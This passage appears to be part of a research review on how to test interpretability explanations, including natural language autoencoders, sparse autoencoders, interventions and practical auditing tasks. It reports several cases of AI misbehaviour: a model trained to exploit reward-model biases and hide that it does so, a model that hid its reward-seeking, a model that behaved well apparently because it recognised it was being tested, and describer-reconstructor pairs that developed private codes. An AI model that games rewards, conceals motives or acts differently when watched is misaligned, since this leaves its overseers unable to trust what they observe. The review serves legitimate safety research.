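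However, in 137 cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, the description hinted at that digit 64 per cent of the time and at the right one only once, so the describer was not simply solving the problem correctly by itself. It was either following Qwen's calculation or making the same mistakes because it started as a copy of Qwen.

### Testing one claim at a time

Explained variance scores a whole description, and readers usually care about particular statements in it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the score depends on those statements, using Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The reconstruction score in this test is based on the cosine between the original and the rebuilt activation:

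$$\tilde{r}=\frac{\cos(\hat{h},h)-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

$c_0$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and unrelated activations, so $\tilde{r}$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. A claim counts as grounded if replacing it lowers $\tilde{r}$ by more than a set threshold.

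The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, which is not comparable with explained variance. But only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were detectably grounded (4.2 per cent at the loosest threshold and 1.6 per cent at the strictest). The reconstruction still mostly worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on the general meaning.

The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the reconstructor responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. In a control test where the topic was known to be present, reconstruction identified it only 28 per cent of the time. Probes on the same activations support the broader finding. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6 per cent of the time and the general topic about 18 per cent. Many of the specifics were probably missing from the activation, so the describer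 had to guess them or leave them out.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares whole descriptions, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor is a generous stand-in, since it trained with the describer and the test compares its output with the real activation. The right description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When another model altered a single claim in the right description, the original beat the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations, which is not clearly better than chance.

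This fits the training procedure, which never compares a description with another description of the same activation. Two texts that differ in one claim are nearly identical, so the reconstructor turns them into nearly identical activations. But the test assumes that the describer's original claims were true, and Lek and colleagues judged 93 per cent of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B to be unsupported or contradicted. Denamganaï's NLA was also built on that model, so many comparisons may have been between two false claims. In those cases, even a perfect judge would have had no reason to prefer the original.

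### Private wording

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on synthetic texts, where a template fixes every fact, and found a different problem. In all five standard training runs, the describer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. For example, the describer might always write "mirror" when a story contains a key. If the reconstructor has learned this link, replacing "mirror" will damage the reconstruction, so the false claim will count as grounded.

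For facts affected by such codes, the share of grounded claims was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of true ones. One code used the part of the description reserved for a fact that appeared later in the text than the activation. The activation could not have contained that fact, so the pair must have used the words to pass on something else, much as jointly trained selectors pass on a label through their choice of words.

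To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on this describer's output. The share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not just worse overall. Another replacement, trained on differently worded templates, gave almost the same results. An independent reconstructor can therefore detect private wording, but it cannot show whether a claim it can interpret is true.

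Researchers have found little sign of codes in NLAs for real language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their parts, and explained variance fell only slightly. In Denamganaï's test, rewording a description did only 2.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with one for another activation. These tests can catch a code that depends on odd phrasing, but they may miss one like "mirror", because a good paraphrase or translation still mentions the mirror. The NLA that started from false statements shows that a real model's activations can be rebuilt from descriptions that are almost entirely untrue.

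Dingeto also tried to train the released describer towards grounding. One method generated many descriptions and kept the best, and the other used reinforcement learning. Both raised the grounding score they optimized, which judged whole clauses, but the separate test of individual claims showed no improvement at any threshold. The describer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units the score counted. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, and Dingeto could detect it only because the test of individual claims had been kept out of the training.

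The remedy that worked changes the target model. During its training, linear classifiers force it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic setting, new describers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. With the small language model Pythia 160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. The method requires further training of the target model and covers only facts chosen in advance. It can show that the model stores a fact but not whether the model uses it.

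### Identifying a state and explaining it

All these tests of truth concern checkable facts, mostly about a text. Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. For example, a state might be described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state by when it occurs, and the second characterizes it by what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case the score would be the same if the second part were missing or false.

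If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. Šekrst and Geld find support for this in Anthropic's deletion test, where false claims on the right theme affected the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. We would expect this if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning. Denamganaï's results also fit the argument, but both experiments directly tested only claims about the text, not claims about what a state does.

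Anthropic defines a good explanation as one that "leads to an accurate reconstruction", but warns in the same announcement that explanations can be wrong. It recommends reading them for themes and confirming findings by independent methods. Some evidence supports reading for themes, since claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, but the same describer wrote every description and may repeat the same mistake, which makes recurrence a weaker check.

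Checking NLA descriptions against other evidence has worked well in some cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance. A different method, which traces the influence of individual features on the output, supported this.

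In both cases, the NLA supplied a hypothesis and something else tested it. Šekrst and Geld accept this use, but object that independent evidence is missing where people most want to use an NLA, such as for finding hidden goals or deliberate deception. Their main example is whether a model privately believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test. Mentions were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, increased or decreased when they adjusted the model's activations accordingly, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

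These results make it unlikely that the describer was inventing the mentions at random, but they don't show what the underlying state is. A state that tracks whether a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark would probably change in the same ways, even if the model had no beliefs about being tested. The difference may not matter when comparing two sets of prompts, but it would when deciding whether a model had behaved well only because it expected to be watched.

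Šekrst and Geld therefore want NLA reports to list identifying and characterizing claims separately and to give the rate of false claims among those that researchers can check. They treat that rate as a minimum for the false-claim rate among claims about the model's reasoning, although nobody has measured whether those claims are less reliable. They also want more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. As an easy first test, they propose editing a characterizing claim and running both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the outputs to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

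## Interventions and practical tasks as checks

A claim about what an internal state does implies that changing the state would change the network's behavior in a particular way. Researchers test such claims with interventions, in which they change the state and observe the output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can compute its own reconstruction score, but the activation it describes doesn't contain the result of an intervention that nobody has run.

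Researchers can also check an explanation by measuring whether it helps someone with a practical task, such as finding out why a model misbehaves. Interventions and practical tasks both stop being independent checks if researchers optimize for them, by searching for the intervention with the largest effect or training an explainer on the task.

### Swapping one state for another

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To see how it arrived at "Austin", they used a replacement model, trained to imitate Claude but built from features that people can read. A feature for Texas became active before the answer. When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento".

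*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats intervention experiments as the best available standard for testing an explanation. The features belong to the replacement model, so the experiment doesn't confirm every detail of how the original model works. But the result comes from the original model, and a replacement that misrepresented it would tend to predict effects that don't occur there.

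One successful swap can still fit more than one description. We would expect "Sacramento" if the internal state represents Texas, but also if it only prepares the word "Austin" and its substitute prepares "Sacramento". Making the same swap while asking for the largest city instead of the capital would distinguish them, since only the first description predicts "Los Angeles". Šekrst and Geld point out that each such experiment takes a lot of human work, while a production model has millions of features.

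### Editing a description

NLAs make interventions easier to set up, because researchers can edit the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two outputs, they changed the activation $h$ at the line break to

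$$h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently work on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

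The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of a token in the formula. The resulting vector increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The setting is fragile, since the size of the reward affects how often Claude gives even numbers, and the behavior did not seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.

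Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and Claude responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the state affects the choice but may not be a belief.

The rabbit experiment has a similar gap. The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a vector that pushes Claude towards mice, but Claude had no plan to write about a mouse before the edit. An edited description can therefore control the model whether or not the original description was true. The disappearance of "rabbit" is closer to a test of the original description, though a strong push in an unrelated direction might also have disrupted the rhyme.

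### Removing what a probe detects

Another intervention deletes information instead of replacing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, published in 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test whether a language model needs the properties that probes can read from it:

1. Fit a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech. Its weights give a direction $w$, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, using $h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$.
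3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and see how much worse it does at its usual task.

For example, if $h=(2,1)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$, then $w\cdot h=2$ and the altered activation is $(0.8,-0.6)$. The probe's score for it is 0, whatever the original word was.

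Removing many directions damages a network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. Removing part-of-speech information made the language model BERT much worse at predicting words than removing random directions did. But removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, even though probes had detected it accurately in the activations. Across properties, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much BERT relied on the property the probe detected.

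Removing the directions that a linear probe finds for a property, then measuring the network's performance, provides information that held-out accuracy cannot, but both possible outcomes need careful interpretation. If performance doesn't change, the network may still represent the property in a non-linear form that linear probes miss. If performance drops, the removed directions may also have held other information the network needed, since a word's part of speech is closely tied to which word it is.

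### Interventions found by search

Interventions are weaker evidence when they are selected for their effect. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for swaps whose effects match a proposed algorithm. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how such a search can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

A network with three neurons shows the mechanism. It receives a number $x$ and should return it. Its activations are $z=(x,0,x)$ and its output is $y=2z_2+z_3$. The first neuron tracks the input but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would strongly affect the output. Only the third neuron passes the input to the output.

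Now take the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third neuron completely. Replace the value along $v$ for an input $x$ with the value for another input $x'$:

$$z\rightarrow\left(x+\frac{x'-x}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right),\qquad y=(x'-x)+x=x'$$

The output changes to $x'$ because the difference recorded by the first neuron carried over into the second and activated it. We would see the same output if $v$ really carried the input to the output. If we swap both neurons completely, the activations become $(x',0,x)$ and the output doesn't change. A small part of the network therefore seems to have more influence than the larger part that contains it, which is a useful warning sign.

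Large networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each feed-forward layer of the small version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found an apparently influential direction in one of these layers for the name-choosing task, which uses sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Most of the direction's influence disappeared when they removed the component that doesn't affect the layer's output. Even swapping the whole layer's activity had little effect.

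In a January 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-neuron network also shows that a direction isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it has no effect on the output. The direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$ includes the neuron that the output ignores, but swapping along it produces $(x',0,x')$, the same activations that $x'$ would normally produce. With $x=0$ and $x'=1$, swapping along the misleading direction instead produces $(0.5,0.5,0)$, which no input can produce. Both directions get a perfect score for interchange interventions, the metric that the search optimizes. Checking whether the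 altered activations resemble natural ones distinguishes the two directions here, provided the search didn't already include that check.

### Demonstrable utility

Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning that an explanation should make a measurable difference to something people care about. They suggest three uses to test: spotting false correlations during development, auditing fairness before release, and helping people make decisions afterwards. They also cite studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations help with any of them.

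An explainer can compute how comprehensive its explanation is, but it can't compute whether the explanation will help someone find an unknown flaw. Measuring that utility requires comparing people or systems that have the explanation with equally capable ones that don't. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), such comparisons have produced many disappointing results.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that a probe using a few interpretable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one using the whole activation, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar requests. The training set had 4,046 examples, and some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are texts that try to get around a model's refusals. The unfamiliar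 set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

The baseline, an ordinary linear probe, had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance.

Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, they did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations lost 0.002 AUROC on new data from the familiar sources, but 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. The reconstructions were missing information that mattered mainly when the requests changed, and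 an average reconstruction error would not reveal this.

### More datasets and a fairer choice of probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied the same idea to 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. With many SAEs and tasks, some SAE probe is likely to beat the other methods on some task by luck. They therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task, and only then looked at its test score. They measured how these test scores changed when SAE probes were added to the five standard methods.

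With enough balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which interpretable features seemed more likely to help. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on a different kind of text than they trained on. SAEs had no average advantage in any of these conditions. The practitioner's procedure relies on clean validation data from the same source as the test data, so for flipped labels and changed texts the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

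In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. For example, SAE probes that combined information from a whole text beat ordinary probes on the last token, but did not consistently beat ordinary probes that also combined information from several tokens. The researchers also warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about, because improving it had not brought matching improvements in their probes.

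These results, together with failures on other tasks, led Smith and colleagues to move away from basic SAE research. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, countered that the probing experiments mainly test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield probes that generalize better. The DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, and that probing was only part of their evidence.

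Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflect people's idea of a harmful request. The network may use a slightly different concept that matches this idea almost all the time. An SAE that found the network's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the human concept, even though the SAE would better predict what the network does.

### Steering a model towards a concept

Directions in activation space can also steer a model, as the rabbit edit did. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 models write fluently about a given concept while still following the user's instruction. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and instruction-following. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

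Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average. ReFT-r1, a method from the benchmark's own developers that learns from labelled examples, scored about 0.54. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.24, and SAE features scored about 0.17. The benchmark took its concepts from the labels of SAE features, which should have favored SAEs because each concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

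The labels may have been part of the problem. They describe the texts that activate a feature, but the feature may have a different effect on what the model writes. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov separated features that detect a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering with SAEs improved two- to threefold on AxBench and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

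The correction strengthens the case for SAEs as a steering tool more than the case for their labels. A label can accurately predict a feature's activity and still be wrong about the feature's effect on the output. Šekrst and Geld describe this difference between identifying a state and explaining it for NLAs.

### Where sparse autoencoders did better

The most consistent successes come when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. While building their dataset, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for detecting harmful requests responded to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The SAEs thus helped them correct the dataset before the main comparison, in which the linear probe outperformed the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in other datasets,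 but also showed that reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest could reveal the same flaws.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, also from 2025, Movva, Peng and colleagues used SAEs to look for patterns in text, such as what makes people click on a headline. Their method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selects features that predict the outcome, and asks a language model to describe them. They tested the descriptions on held-out data. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as recent methods based on language models, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. It was also better at recovering known patterns in synthetic data.

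Jiang, Sun and colleagues found similar advantages later that year in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Smith and Nanda, who had worked on the negative DeepMind results, were coauthors. When they compared collections of text, they found larger differences using SAE features than using language models, at one-half to one-eighth of the cost. In one comparison, they found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models.

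SAEs can also help when the right training data are missing. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier trained to identify people's professions from short biographies in which gender and profession coincided perfectly. They read descriptions of the features the classifier relied on and removed the features related to gender, without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected, but still thinks interpretability could solve harder versions for which almost no other method would work.

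These successes support a narrower claim than the one that first made many researchers enthusiastic about SAEs. A feature that reveals a pattern in headlines is useful whether or not any network uses it in its computation. Clustering, a general way of sorting data into groups, can likewise be very helpful without giving a complete account of the data. One participant in the discussion with Marks said SAEs are closer to clustering than to a method that finds the "true" directions of a language model, and Marks agreed.

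### Finding a hidden motive

NLAs had their clearest practical success in an auditing game, in which an investigator looks for a problem that someone deliberately put into a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of the reward models used to train language models. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly liked that.

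The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working with different sets of tools. To win, it had to discover both the odd behaviors and that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases. According to Anthropic, the investigator won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and no access to the target's training data, and less than 3 per cent of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

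Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several limits on this advantage. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors found. It also gave no benefit when the investigator could search only the early training documents, because a search for "reward model" led almost directly to the invented study. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version, although they had helped in earlier work when their training data included those documents. The team also extended an existing grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they had found that the old rule undervalued it. This change favored tools that provide such evidence.

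The describer began as a copy of the target, so it may have known about the Oxford study before it read any activation. Its descriptions could mention the study partly from its own memory, much as a describer may do some of the arithmetic itself. Such descriptions are still valuable to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, but the win doesn't prove that the activation contained what the description reported.

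### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Planted motives may be unusually easy to find, so in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviors that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of real prompts and flags unexpected responses. An investigating agent then edits each flagged prompt in different ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

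In one case, misleading argument names caused Gemma 3 27B to misread a piece of code. The function `randomNum(max, min)` adds its second argument to a random number, so `randomNum(10, 2)` can return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the arguments "a" and "b".

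In the test, a separate predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, predicts whether a given edit would change the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The baseline predictor is given only the conversation and the proposed edit. Other versions can also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). They can't change the prompt or the activations, because that would be equivalent to running the experiment.

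None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROC changed as follows compared with the baseline:

| Tool | Up to 2 uses per claim | Up to 5 uses | Up to 10 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| NLA | −0.008 | −0.012 | −0.006 |
| SAE | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.001 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in every case. The result was similar for a smaller target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this brought no improvement.

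The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes corrected its answer but about as often was misleading or left out what mattered. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. The NLA's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behavior.

This helps explain the difference from the auditing game. A planted motive shows up as something foreign, such as a study that never comes up in the conversation. In CHIVE the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters. Nobody knows how well an ideal tool could do, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The test also covers only causes that a clean edit can isolate, but people most want interpretability for questions such as whether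 a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its behavior.

### A useful explanation can be false

An explanation can help with a practical task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose random highlights help users because the highlights' appearance reveals whether the answer is right. A false account of an NLA's activation can likewise lead an investigator to the right training data. Success at the task confirms that the explanation carried useful information, but that information may be in a part of the text other than the claim readers care about.

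A true explanation can also fail a practical test. Suppose a tool reveals the correct cause of a behavior in 40 per cent of cases, but a predictor who reads only the conversation already finds the cause in all of those cases. The tool then adds nothing, even though its explanations are all correct. The same tool might look impressive next to a weaker predictor, so the result of a practical test depends on the baseline as well as the explanation.

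Marks concludes that when a baseline matches an interpretability method, the method's earlier success was less impressive than it seemed, and tasks on which interpretability has an advantage are rarer than people thought. Neither conclusion means the explanation was wrong. If a simple word search finds the same incriminating documents as an SAE, the SAE has no practical advantage on that task, but its features may still be accurate.

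A strong baseline can weaken even the common defense that explanations are useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to find the cause of a behavior, including the unexpected replies in Russian. They described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. They accept that tools can still help generate hypotheses when someone has to scan thousands of conversations.

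### When the task becomes the target

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, bases a research program on practical tasks. It recommends starting from a goal for AI safety, choosing a stand-in task that researchers can measure today, and using the simplest method that works. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in a test at Anthropic, but researchers suspected that the model had recognized it was being tested. After they subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. This showed that the first result was too reassuring, and the researchers learned it without a full account of the model.

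A stand-in task is itself a metric, so researchers who work towards it for long enough may find methods that do well on the task and contribute nothing to the goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and advise researchers to keep trying to break their own tasks and to replace those that no longer track the goal. But when the goal concerns future models, it is hard to tell whether a task still tracks it, because nobody can yet measure success on those models directly.

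Others object to giving up the aim of fully understanding how networks work. One commenter argued that researchers who must justify each project by its expected benefit will avoid the kind of open-ended, curiosity-driven work that led to Newton's and Darwin's discoveries. Leo Gao of OpenAI responded to the pragmatic turn by defending the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The disagreement is partly about timing, because the pragmatic approach makes most sense if powerful models will arrive before researchers reach a full understanding.

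Karvonen and colleagues have already used the CHIVE test as a training target, training two models to predict how edits would change the models' own behavior. Both models improved substantially on new behaviors, on prompts from a different source, and on an older test in which the prompt hints at an answer. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on the new behaviors, so the training taught them something that generalized beyond the training examples.

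Training the models to write explanations gave less encouraging results. On new behaviors, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific predictions were often wrong. A practical test with only weak predictors would have made the training look successful.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the language model Qwen3.6 27B a second role as an observer that answers questions about the model's usual behavior. Its training includes CHIVE-style questions, with rewards based on what the model actually does. The final tests use tasks excluded from training, such as detecting flattery, lies and cheating on programming tests. On these, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a stronger model that read the conversation and 0.796 for activation oracles.

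The gain on new tasks is good evidence against simple overfitting to the training questions, but weaker evidence that the observer reads the model's internal states. Two other models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper attributes to their lack of access to Qwen's internals. But both also did much worse than the outside model without this training, so they may just have learned the task badly. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two smaller models and found that each could learn to predict the other as accurately as it predicted itself.

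The training also changed the monitored model. Every other monitoring method worked better on average on the trained model than on the original, even though a separate part of the training was meant to preserve the model's ordinary behavior. A monitor's better score after such training may therefore come from the model becoming easier to monitor, and the same monitor may do worse on a model that hasn't had this training.
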